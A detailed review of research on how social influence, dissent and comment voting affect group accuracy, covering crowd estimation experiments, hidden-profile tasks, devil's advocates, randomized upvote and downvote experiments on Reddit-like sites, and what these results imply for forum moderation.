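Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied whose estimates people could see. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, the candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They placed 1,040 of them in networks of 40 people and the rest in eight control groups of 40, whose members saw no one else's answers. Everyone answered each question three times. Between rounds, network members saw the average answer of the people they were linked to.

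In 13 of the networks, each member was linked to four others. In the other 13, one randomly chosen person was linked to all 39 others, who were not linked to each other. Those 39 therefore saw only that person's answer.

In the equal networks, the spread of answers shrank by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the groups became more accurate. The average member's error fell by 23%, the error of the group's median answer by 12% and the error of its mean answer by 10%. The mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 networks. In the control groups, the error of the mean did not change significantly.

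The mean can improve when people with more accurate answers revise them less. Suppose five members answer 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the truth is 100. If they all move halfway toward the mean of 80, the mean stays at 80. But if the member who said 100 doesn't move, the answers become 70, 75, 80, 85 and 100, and the mean rises to 82. In the experiment, people whose first answers were more accurate did revise them less, even after Becker and colleagues allowed for how far those answers were from their neighbors'. Networks in which this tendency was stronger also improved more.

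In the centralized networks, the outcome depended on the central person's first answer. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that answer pulled the group toward the truth and rose by about a fifth when it pulled the group away. Overall, these networks did not reliably improve. The central person could help even with an answer less accurate than the group's mean. In Becker's example, the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90. A central member who says 120 is further from the truth but still pulls the group in the right direction.

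A forum where everyone reads the same few prominent users is closer to the centralized network. But the experiment chose its central people at random, and forums don't. If a forum's prominent users have a record of being right, their influence could make the group more accurate. Such a record would have helped little in this experiment, though, because a person's error on one kind of question was almost uncorrelated with their error on another (average correlation below 0.05).

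### Showing the consensus on 1,000 questions

Most of these experiments used a narrow set of questions, but Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, used 1,000 questions on 50 topics, including flags, dog breeds, product prices and the chances of political events. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people, whom they randomly assigned to see no other answers, the three most recent answers, the three answers that other people had given with the most confidence, or the current consensus. The consensus was the median answer so far for numerical questions and the three most popular answers, in order, for multiple-choice questions.

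In the table, the crowd's rank is the percentage of individuals answering alone whom the crowd's answer beat on a typical question.

| What participants saw | Crowd's rank, numerical questions | Average relative error, numerical questions | Crowd's rank, multiple choice | Questions the crowd got right, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 0.22 | 60 | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69 | 0.17 | 60 | 72% |
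| Three most confident answers | 67 | 0.16 | 59 | 71% |
| Current consensus | 63 | 0.19 | 57 | 67% |

Of the three displays, only the consensus significantly changed the crowd's rank, lowering it. On multiple-choice questions, seeing the consensus led the crowd to give about five fewer correct answers in every hundred.

The numerical results are harder to interpret because the crowd that saw the consensus ranked lower than the crowd that saw nothing but also had a lower average error. A few very bad answers can dominate an average error, while rank depends on how the crowd compares with individuals on each question. If a crowd's errors on two questions change from 2% and 80% to 6% and 60%, its average error falls from 41% to 33%. But it may drop many places on the first question, where many individuals were close to the truth, and gain only a few on the second. The case against showing the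 consensus is therefore stronger for the multiple-choice questions, where both measures got worse.

Simoiu and colleagues attribute the damage to poor early answers. In every condition, the first three people to answer a question saw no one else's answers. When those three did badly, crowds that saw recent or confident answers later recovered. Crowds that saw the consensus did not, even though they were also shown how many answers it summarized. This resembles the information cascades in the previous section.

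The same experiment is relevant to whether forums should give some users more influence. On some topics, such as the populations of countries, the same people did well on question after question, and the best of them consistently beat the crowd. Hardly anyone did so on other topics, such as retail prices. Giving more weight to people with a good record makes sense for the first kind of topic if the record measures accuracy, but karma may not measure it.

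### Deliberately wrong answers

Whether moderators improve a community's accuracy by removing false answers depends partly on whether seeing those answers misleads people. In *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020) tested how planted answers affect people's estimates. They asked 180 people to estimate 32 quantities, including city populations and astronomical figures. Participants gave an answer, saw either one earlier final answer or the average of three, and answered again. Without telling them, the researchers had mixed in artificial answers, which made up 0%, 20% or 43% of the sequence and ranged from far too low to far too high.

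Many participants moved only part of the way toward the estimates they saw, which limited the damage. People also tend to underestimate large quantities, so planted answers that were too high could offset this bias and make the group more accurate. Planted answers that did not offset it could make the group less accurate. In the previous section's example, an estimate of 150 balanced several low ones through simple averaging. Here the high answers also changed other people's estimates.

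In a later experiment, members of the same team built a filter to exploit this (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021, *Crowd control*). They started from a regularity in people's errors on 98 earlier questions, where the logarithm of the median estimate was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. When the true value is 10,000, the typical median is about 4,000, and when it is a million, the median is about 250,000. Dividing the logarithm of a group's median by 0.9 therefore gives a rough estimate of the logarithm of the true value.

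The researchers tested the idea on 216 students in groups of 12. After giving a first estimate, each student saw one to eleven estimates from others in the group. Software chose these either at random, by closeness to the group's median, or by closeness to the corrected median. The group's accuracy improved most with the corrected median, although the students did not know that software was selecting what they saw.

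This filter, like the one in the dot-counting threads, favored high answers. The dot-counting filter showed the highest answers available and overshot, while this one favored answers slightly above the middle, by an amount that matched the known bias. The researchers could choose the right amount because they had dozens of similar questions with known answers, and the bias was nearly the same in the new experiment. A forum moderator who suspects that members are too pessimistic about an open research question rarely has comparable evidence.

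### Why the experiments disagree

Question difficulty explains some of the disagreement. In the dot-counting threads, it was mainly on hard images that seeing recent guesses helped and seeing filtered ones hurt. Lorenz and colleagues likewise report that social influence did less harm on easier questions and among more confident people.

A question can also be tricky, meaning that people are likely to answer it confidently and wrongly. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory experiments in which people answered questions, including purely logical ones, anonymously and knowing very little about each other. A group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was. Most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided, so a group whose members are nearly all confident may have few who are ready to learn. Research forums probably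 discuss some tricky questions, but it is hard to tell which ones are tricky until someone has answered them.

Social influence can do little to improve a group's average if the first estimates are unbiased, because the average is already about right. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) point out in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* that sharing biased estimates tends to draw people toward the wrong answer. They propose making use of the people who resist influence. This fits the results from the equal networks, where more accurate members changed their answers less, but it would backfire in groups where the people who resist are mistaken.

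The choice between the mean and the median can change a study's conclusion. When the Zurich students first estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometer, their median answer was 130, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 2,644. If a researcher shows people a mean like that, those who guessed low will raise their estimates, which at first brings them closer to the truth.

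For example, suppose the truth is 100 and five people answer 50, 60, 70, 80 and 640. The median is 70 and the mean is 180. If everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the mean, the median rises to 97.5, close to the truth, and the mean stays at 180. If they keep moving until they all agree, everyone ends up at 180. A researcher who judged accuracy by the median would find that a little influence helped and a lot harmed, while one who used the mean would find no effect.

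Lorenz and colleagues noticed a version of this in their own data. They measured the group's view by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large answers than an ordinary mean does. It started slightly too low, and showing students the ordinary mean pulled it upward, so the group's error fell a little. They treated this drop in error as minor. Becker, who ran simulations based on their data, argues that the experiment was too small to detect a real improvement. The results from Zurich and from the equal networks may therefore conflict less than they appear to.

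Researchers disagree about how much the shape of the network explains. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalyzes four experiments with a total of 4,002 participants and concludes that network structure can't predict the effect of social influence without also considering the group's first estimates.

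For example, suppose the truth is 100 and five people answer 70, 80, 90, 100 and 360, for a mean of 140. If everyone adopts the answer of one person chosen at random, the group ends up closer to the truth than 140 in four cases out of five. A single influential member would therefore usually help this group, although adopting the answer of 360 would leave it much further from the truth. If the answers were 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 instead, the mean would be exactly right, and adopting one person's answer could not improve on it.

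### From estimates to forum threads

These results apply most directly to visible scores. A forum that shows a comment's karma before readers form an opinion gives them something like the consensus display, which lowered the crowd's rank and let early errors persist. Visible ratings also biased later ratings in a randomized experiment on a Reddit-like website that Simoiu and colleagues cite. This is a reason to hide scores while a thread is new, although the loss was only a few percentage points and forum readers can also judge by the comments themselves.

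The dot-counting threads are a weaker guide to downranking, because their filter promoted extremes. Forums more often promote popular views and hide minority ones. This is closer to showing only the estimates nearest the group's median, which would make the group look more united than it is but would not necessarily push its answers up or down. But if most members erred in the same direction, such a filter would hide the answers most likely to correct them. A forum that ranked comments by the attention they attracted might more closely resemble the dot-counting experiment, if alarming or extravagant claims attracted the most.

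Forum readers can also look for mistakes in the reasoning of a highly ranked comment, whereas someone who sees a guess of 5,000 dots can only decide whether to trust it. This might make forum readers harder to mislead than people were in the dot-counting threads, but reasoning that is wrong and persuasive might make them easier to mislead.

Participants had no reputation to protect, belonged to no faction, and earned money for being right rather than for agreeing. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out leaders, persuasion and group pressure, and answers still converged. Forum members who want karma, or who don't want to be seen as opponents of the group, have more reason to conform. They may also know much more about their subject than participants in a dot-estimation task know about theirs. Experts who don't change their minds could then improve the group's view, as accurate participants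 did in the equal networks.

Finally, moderation can change who belongs to a forum and what they dare to say, but these experiments tested neither effect. The researchers decided who was in each group, and nobody could ban anyone. Participants were expected to enter a number even if they disagreed with every guess they saw, whereas a forum member in that position can leave without posting.

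## Experiments on dissent in group discussion

Forum members give reasons as well as conclusions, and a reason can include a fact that nobody else in the discussion knew. In the experiments below, people talked or typed messages to one another, and researchers usually studied the effect of a dissenter. Only some of the experiments measured whether the group reached a correct answer. Others counted ideas, recorded verdicts or tracked shifts of opinion, and their results are weaker evidence about accuracy.

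### The hidden-profile task

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment on how well groups use what their members know. They gave groups a problem now called a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone knows favor a wrong option. The group can identify the best option only if members share facts that no one else in the group has.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three jurors all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. If every fact carries equal weight, each juror has more evidence for guilt than against it, so a vote before any discussion would be unanimous for conviction. But together the jurors know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones, so they should acquit.

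Groups do badly at hidden-profile tasks. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best option when all members had all the information, but only 18% did when the profile was hidden. A later analysis of 65 such studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden.

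One reason is that groups often begin by comparing preferences and settle on the most popular one before anyone has laid out the facts. Another is that widely known facts are more likely to come up. If each of three members has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three will come up 87.5% of the time, and a fact known to one will come up 50% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In the jury example, both tendencies make the exonerating facts less likely to come up.

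In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups whose information was meant to divide them between two wrong options chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups meant to agree on one wrong option. The researchers had expected disagreement to help. However, the experiment was a poor test of disagreement because the researchers controlled only what people read, and many participants did not form the intended preferences. At most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of opinion.

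### When nobody starts with the right answer

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what they preferred before putting them into groups. Each of their 135 three-student groups had to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. Each student read only six of each candidate's ten attributes.

| Candidate | All ten attributes | The six each student read |
|---|---|---|
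| The best candidate | 7 favorable, 3 unfavorable | 3 favorable, 3 unfavorable |
| Each of the other three | 4 favorable, 6 unfavorable | 4 favorable, 2 unfavorable |

The students memorized their facts, named a favorite candidate and handed back the sheets. The experimenters assembled groups with different mixes of favorites. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others didn't, then asked for a unanimous decision.

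| Group before discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups whose members all started out wrong were much more likely to end up right if they disagreed with each other. Videos of the discussions suggest why. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. One unanimous group exchanged preferences and chose its candidate without mentioning a single fact. Members of divided groups argued for longer about the candidates they favored, and in doing so also brought up more facts about the best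 candidate, which statistically accounted for their advantage.

Longer discussion is probably not enough by itself, since several earlier studies increased the amount of discussion without significantly improving decisions. Members of divided groups were also less inclined to keep repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported their own favorite.

The difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant (p = .044), and one more correct answer among the unanimous groups would have made it non-significant. The 62% figure has a different weakness, which is that the experimenters could not randomly assign which students preferred the best candidate. Students who saw that candidate's merits in a mixed set of facts may have been better judges, or better at arguing, than the rest.

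In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a lone dissenter helped less. Groups with one dissenter chose correctly 5% of the time, and unanimous groups never did. Groups in which each of the three members favored a different candidate were right half the time, but there were only three candidates, so one member always favored the right one. In the 2006 experiment, a two-to-one split worked as well as a three-way split. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the best candidate's advantage was clearer in the later task, so groups needed less discussion to see it.

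### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A forum that has lost its dissenters could ask loyal members to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether such a devil's advocate can replace someone who really disagrees. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which groups of four people, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Everyone initially favored a low amount. The messages each participant received from the other three were scripted.

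In some groups, all the scripted members agreed with the participant. In others, one of them argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both cases. Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defense of their original view.

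*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants thought the advocate agreed with the position she argued, thought she disagreed with it, or did not know her opinion. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, they proposed solutions. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any kind of devil's advocate, even one who was thought to agree with what she argued. This may be because people see little point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part. The "sincere" dissenter was also an accomplice typing from a script, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about her.

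Neither experiment used a task with a correct answer, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better. They also cite reviews that found that appointing a devil's advocate improves group decisions, although this might be because it gives the discussion structure. A devil's advocate could be better than no challenge and still be worse than a real opponent.

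The form of the exercise may matter too. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Groups using a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which someone also argues for a rival plan, but they took longer to finish. Nemeth describes a more demanding exercise at the investment firm Finchwood Capital in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After choosing a stock, the firm's staff spend several days writing a case against the purchase and then answer questions about it. She considers this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, but the interview includes no measure of whether it improves the firm's choices.

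### One ally against a majority

A dissenter can also affect a group without contributing any facts. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after other members of their group, who were working for him, had given the same wrong answer. Cohen and Berryessa (2026) write in *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* that people sometimes went along with the mistaken majority, but much less often when even one other member gave a different answer. Nemeth told Schlitz that a dissenter has this effect even when the dissenter is also wrong.

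Asch's experiments suggest that removing a visible dissenter could also silence people who share the doubt but won't voice it alone, even if the dissenter's comment contained nothing new. But Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, so those who stopped conforming became more accurate. On a hard research question, the majority may be right, and people who feel free to ignore it may become less accurate.

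Majorities usually prevail anyway. According to Nemeth, a jury's final verdict matches the majority on its first ballot almost 90% of the time. This could happen without pressure on the minority, since the side with more evidence will often start with more votes.

Cohen and Berryessa ran seven mock juries in which five students and a trained accomplice discussed a criminal case by video. When the five students agreed, as they did in six of the juries, the accomplice voted the other way and argued for her position. The researchers expected jurors to move toward her view. Instead, all six participants who had privately chosen "not guilty" beforehand chose "guilty" afterwards. Jurors did engage seriously with ambiguous evidence and with each other's reasoning. But this was a small pilot without a randomly assigned comparison group, and nobody knew the right verdict, so it can't show whether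 the dissent made jurors more or less accurate.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, studied how a minority opinion survives in a larger network. They placed 456 Chinese students in 16 networks of about 28 people and asked them to rate their opinions from 1 to 99 on matters such as the cause of the US-China trade war. Students saw the ratings of five others, without any reasons, and could revise their own over three rounds.

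In half of the networks, the researchers quietly connected people with minority views to one another, so that three of the five opinions each of them first saw came from the same minority. These members kept their views longer, and the majority moved closer to them. When the researchers instead showed everyone mostly opinions like their own, the minority became more cohesive but had less influence. A forum could apparently help a minority view persist by letting its supporters find one another, but the majority would still have to see what they wrote. The questions had no correct answers, so a minority that was wrong might have gained just as much influence.

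### Discussions that improved estimates

Other researchers have let disagreement arise naturally and measured how much discussion improves accuracy. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* reports that 75% of groups solved a reasoning problem about stabilizing the climate after discussing it, compared with 38% of individuals working alone.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger experiment, with an audience of 5,180 people. Everyone wrote down estimates for eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

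The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first estimates. Individuals also improved, with 31% less error after discussion. Answering a second time was not enough to explain these improvements, because the average of people's second answers improved by less than 3% on questions they had not discussed.

The average of four group answers can be more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual guesses because averaging cancels errors in different directions but not errors that people share. Suppose the truth is 100 and individual guesses average 70. However many people answer, their average will stay about 30 too low. If discussion raises the average group answer to 90, with a standard deviation of 50 between groups, one group will typically be off by about 51, which is worse than the crowd, but the average of four groups will be off by only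 about 27. In the experiment, group answers were likewise less biased than the averages of their members' first guesses, but one or two group answers were no better than the five or ten individual guesses behind them.

After discussion, estimates became more similar within each group but differed more between groups. Averaging the estimates of five people from five different groups was therefore more accurate than averaging those of five people from one group, and more accurate than averaging everyone's first estimates. For a forum, this is a reason to let several separate discussions of a question run before combining their conclusions. A single thread that everyone reads is more like one very large group. With separate discussions, disagreement between groups may partly substitute for disagreement within them.

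The group answers were also more accurate than those produced by seven simple ways of combining the members' first guesses, including taking the median and following the most confident person. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

To find out what kind of reasoning helps, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) compared groups that combined their first guesses with groups that broke the question into parts. For instance, people who don't know the height of the Eiffel Tower might compare it to a 100-story building with 3.5-meter floors, which gives 350 meters, only 26 meters too high.

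In their first study, 125 groups of four discussed such questions in text chatrooms. Ten trained raters judged how each group had reached its answer. Groups that relied more on breaking the problem into parts made smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20) and would account for only about 4% of the variation in error. These groups had not been more accurate before the discussion, and groups that had longer conversations were not significantly more accurate.

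In the second study, groups told to break the problem into parts did better than groups told to combine their first guesses, which is stronger evidence that the method itself helps. In the third, people gained more from using the method together than alone. Breaking a problem into parts also makes disagreement more useful, because a critic can dispute one assumption, such as the number of floors, and others can work out how much changing it would affect the answer. This is harder when a critic says only that the final estimate is too high.

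Language models benefit from discussion under some of the same conditions. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 events, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and revise their own. Groups of three different models improved by about 4% on log loss, a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, although the gain was statistically significant only when all three had the same background information. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve, and discussion had no clear effect on calibration. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, let small models from three companies discuss the number of disks in a jar, the merits of research papers and the results of the 2026 soccer World Cup. Mixed groups beat the average of their members' first answers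 on all three tasks. Groups of copies of a single model, tested only on the disks and papers, did not improve. The best single model was more accurate than the mixed group on every task, but it was not always the same model, so users could not have known in advance which to pick. Both studies used small or older models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

### Time and cohesion

In the pilot-selection experiment, dissent made discussions about 70% longer, but divided groups spent less time per correct decision. They needed about 60 minutes of discussion for each one, with or without a member who was right at the start, while unanimous groups needed about 213. When a group already has the right answer, though, the extra time doesn't improve accuracy. On a forum, dissent takes up many more people's time, since hundreds of members may read an argument between two of them.

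Dissent can also damage relations within a group. Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor (2017), in *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, studied 537 students who worked in 92 groups for a semester. At the end, the students rated how much dissent there had been in their group and how accepted they had felt. Groups that reported more dissent also reported less acceptance.

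After controlling for group size and the share of women, the researchers found that dissent was significantly associated with more complex maps only in groups where people felt an average or high level of acceptance. Without those controls, the correlation between dissent and complexity was only 0.14. Complexity is also a doubtful substitute for accuracy, because it reflects the number and variety of connections, whether or not they are correct.

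Curşeu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding about a situation unusually similar to a ban. When a dissenter left a group, the group's shared understanding became more complex, apparently because members no longer felt threatened. A group might therefore benefit from hearing a dissenter and benefit again when they leave. But this group had already heard the dissenter's views, and a forum that refuses to publish such views would miss the first benefit.

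### From the presence of dissent to its removal

Most of these experiments compare groups that have a dissenter with groups that never had one. When a forum bans someone, other members may already have read that person's arguments, and the experiments do not measure how those members react to the ban.

Removing a member can also do harm without taking away any essential facts. Suppose one of the three students in the pilot-selection task had left before the discussion. Together, the other two would still have known five favorable and three unfavorable facts about the best candidate, and four of each about every other candidate. They could still have found the right answer by pooling these facts, but they would have had less reason to do so if the student who left was the only one who disagreed.

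The design of hidden-profile experiments also favors dissent. The facts that everyone knows point to the wrong answer, so there are many opportunities for dissent to correct a mistake and few for it to lead a group away from a correct view. Suppose one forum question in ten is like this, and dissent raises the chance of a correct answer on those questions from 7% to 26%, as in the experiment. Overall accuracy would rise by about 1.9 percentage points. That gain would disappear if dissent also led the forum to abandon a correct answer on just over 2% of the other questions. These experiments don't measure how often that happens.

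The dissenters were also unusually easy to deal with. They were civil and stayed on topic, and none had a history of quarrels with the group or posted the same objection every week. The students choosing a pilot all wanted the same result and had reliable facts to contribute. Forum moderators often have to decide whether to ban someone who does quarrel or repeat objections, and who may have no information that other members lack. The experiments therefore support keeping a polite critic with new information more strongly than keeping an abusive one without any.

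Finally, the groups were small, and most had to reach a shared answer, so members could not easily ignore an objection. Forum members can skip a comment or leave a thread unresolved. Keeping a dissenting post online can therefore produce the longer and more balanced discussions that helped the students only if readers find the post and some of them answer it.

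## Field studies of upvotes and downvotes

Dissenters on a large forum may not be heard as they would be in a small discussion group, because votes help determine which comments people read. Accuracy therefore depends partly on how people vote. The studies below examine whether early votes distort later ones and whether voters punish disagreement. Most measured scores or behavior, and only one, which used a simulated online course, tested what readers had learned.

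### A planted first vote

A comment may have a high score because it is good or because its first few readers happened to like it. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly started new comments with an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed news-discussion site similar to Reddit. Because the votes were assigned at random, the three groups of comments were about equally good on average.

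The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. If five readers in a hundred would normally have upvoted it, between six and seven would now do so. Later readers saw the extra upvotes too, and the effect accumulated, so comments with a planted upvote ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. They made some readers more likely to downvote and others more likely to upvote, and the two responses canceled out in the final ratings. Aral's explanation, quoted in MIT News, is that people are more skeptical of negative influence and tend to correct it. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to the same outlet that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive. A forum whose members downvote freely might therefore see less correction.

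The effect of a planted upvote also varied by topic. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, while those on economics, information technology and general news did not. Nobody has established why, so it is hard to predict whether a research forum would show herding.

Planted votes might have raised scores by attracting a different set of voters instead of changing anyone's opinion. Taylor reports little evidence of this in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. The planted votes drew more people to vote, but they also changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

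### When a downvote also hides the comment

Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment. The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied showed new comments in chronological order, so a downvote did not move them. Many forums instead sort comments by score and collapse those below a threshold, which may prevent the correction.

Suppose each person who reads an unfairly downvoted comment has a 2% chance of restoring its score. If 100 people read it, the chance that at least one restores the score is about 87%. If the forum collapses the comment and only 10 of the 100 click to open it, the chance falls to about 18%. This is an inference, because Muchnik and colleagues did not test a forum that collapses comments. The few people who open a collapsed comment might also be more likely than other readers to restore its score, which would make the drop smaller.

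Experiments on Reddit, where votes do affect a comment's position, give the inference some support. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) used software to pick a new post every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014. After a delay of up to an hour, the software randomly gave the post an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It recorded the final score four days later, and the researchers subtracted any vote they had added. They ran a parallel experiment on comments in the same way.

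| | Average effect of a planted upvote | Average effect of a planted downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments listed by time (Muchnik and colleagues) | 25% higher | No significant change |
| Reddit posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | No clear change | 37% lower |

Reddit showed only 200 comments per thread by default, and Glenski and Weninger suggest that in large threads a single downvote may have been enough to push a comment out of view. They did not record each comment's position, so they could not check this.

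In the comment experiment, the software was meant to choose the three treatments equally often, but the final sample contained 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 controls. Chance would almost never produce such a large imbalance. If some kinds of comment were more likely to drop out of one group than another, the 37% figure could be too high or too low. The 93,019 posts were divided almost evenly, so the results for posts are more trustworthy.

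Planted votes affected some posts more than others. A planted upvote made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000 but left the median score unchanged at 2. A planted downvote lowered the median from 2 to 1. Most posts attracted little attention either way, and a small early advantage mattered mainly for the few that could become very popular. Few people cast these early votes. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) estimate in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, their first report on the posts, that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view.

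An early vote might influence readers through the score it gives a comment or by changing which comments they see. The difference matters to a forum choosing its rules because hiding scores addresses only the first effect. If the forum still sorts by the hidden scores, a comment with unlucky early votes will still be placed lower. Random order would avoid this. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order produced the least biased ratings but may have shown readers a lot of uninteresting material. Ranking by popularity produced inconsistent results because small early differences affected the final ratings.

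### Whether visible votes select better explanations

Herding changes scores, but it does not necessarily leave readers with worse material. Early voters may be right, and a visible score may draw attention to a good comment that others would have missed. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) tested this in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* by measuring how much people learned from the explanations that voters chose.

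They recruited participants online for two short courses, one on programming and one on styles of art.

1. Ten people in each course answered questions and explained their answers.
2. Four groups of 25 people upvoted the explanations they thought were good. One group saw no votes and read the explanations in random order. The other three saw the running totals, with the most popular explanations at the top.
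3. About 100 new people for each set of explanations took a test with only two explanations per lesson to help them. These were a voting group's two favorites, two chosen at random, or the two that the researchers had graded highest.

People who read explanations chosen by visible voting reported learning significantly more than those who read explanations chosen by hidden voting. They also had higher test scores on average, but this difference was not significant. Neither group saw any votes, so an explanation's popularity could not have influenced them.

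Professors not otherwise involved in the study gave about equal grades to the explanations from visible and hidden voting. They gave higher grades to the explanations the researchers chose, but people who read those did no better on the tests. In the art course, those readers did significantly worse than people who read the explanations from visible voting. An expert's opinion of an explanation is apparently an imperfect guide to how much it helps a beginner.

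Each course had only one hidden-voting group, and its 25 members determined what roughly 100 test-takers read. A different 25 might have chosen better explanations, so the study provides weaker evidence than its number of participants suggests. It also can't separate the effect of seeing votes from the effect of sorting by them.

The result contrasts with Simoiu and colleagues' experiment, where seeing the consensus made crowds less accurate on multiple-choice questions. People in that experiment saw only answers, whereas voters in the simulated course could read the reasoning and had just had a lesson on the subject, which may have kept them from backing a bad answer that took an early lead. Fewer voters can recognize a good argument so reliably on an open research question.

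### Voting for what one agrees with

Reddit tells users in its rules of conduct not to "downvote an otherwise acceptable post because you do not personally like it." According to *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021), only some users follow this advice. A Reddit community devoted to unpopular opinions asks members to vote differently from the rest of Reddit and reward opinions that really are unpopular. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) quotes a member who complains that people instead upvote opinions they share and believe to be unpopular elsewhere.

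Survey answers suggest a preference for agreement that is real but far from absolute. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Reddit users said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of the views they shared and 65.4% of the views they opposed. If those answers matched their behavior, a comment that 80% of voters agreed with would get upvotes from about 79% of them:

0.8 × 83.0% + 0.2 × 65.4% ≈ 79%

An equally good comment that only 20% of people agreed with would get upvotes from about 69%. This would give the majority view an advantage of about 15%, which sorting could enlarge. But the survey did not record actual votes, and people may overstate how generously they treat their opponents.

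*LW anchoring experiment*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, compared the effects of empty praise and empty criticism on LessWrong. Starting in February 2012, Gwern used a second account to leave the first comment on 17 new posts. A coin toss determined whether each comment began with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "just enough math" or "not enough math". The posts that received praise ended with more karma on average, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = .11).

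The planted critical comments ended with an estimated average score of about −6.4, and the planted approving ones with about −0.3. Gwern concludes that LessWrong's users were hostile to poorly reasoned criticism but not to equally empty praise. This does not show how they would have treated a well-argued objection, and a complaint about a post's math is not necessarily dissent from the community's beliefs. But if members apply a higher standard to criticism than to praise, high-scoring comments will make the community look more united than it is.

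The wording of a vote button may influence what people vote for. The Center for Media Engagement's *Engagement Buttons* suggests that "Like" could lead readers to judge political comments by whether they agree with them. UT Austin's *Respect Button Is Better for Democracy Than Like Button, Study Finds* (2013) describes an experiment in which more than 700 readers of online news saw identical comments with a button labeled "Like", "Recommend" or "Respect". Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco's *Like, Recommend, or Respect?* reports that in some cases readers who saw "Respect" clicked on more comments they disagreed with and fewer they agreed with. The effect was inconsistent, but it suggests that voters can partly separate approval from agreement when a forum asks them to. LessWrong goes further by giving agreement its own vote.

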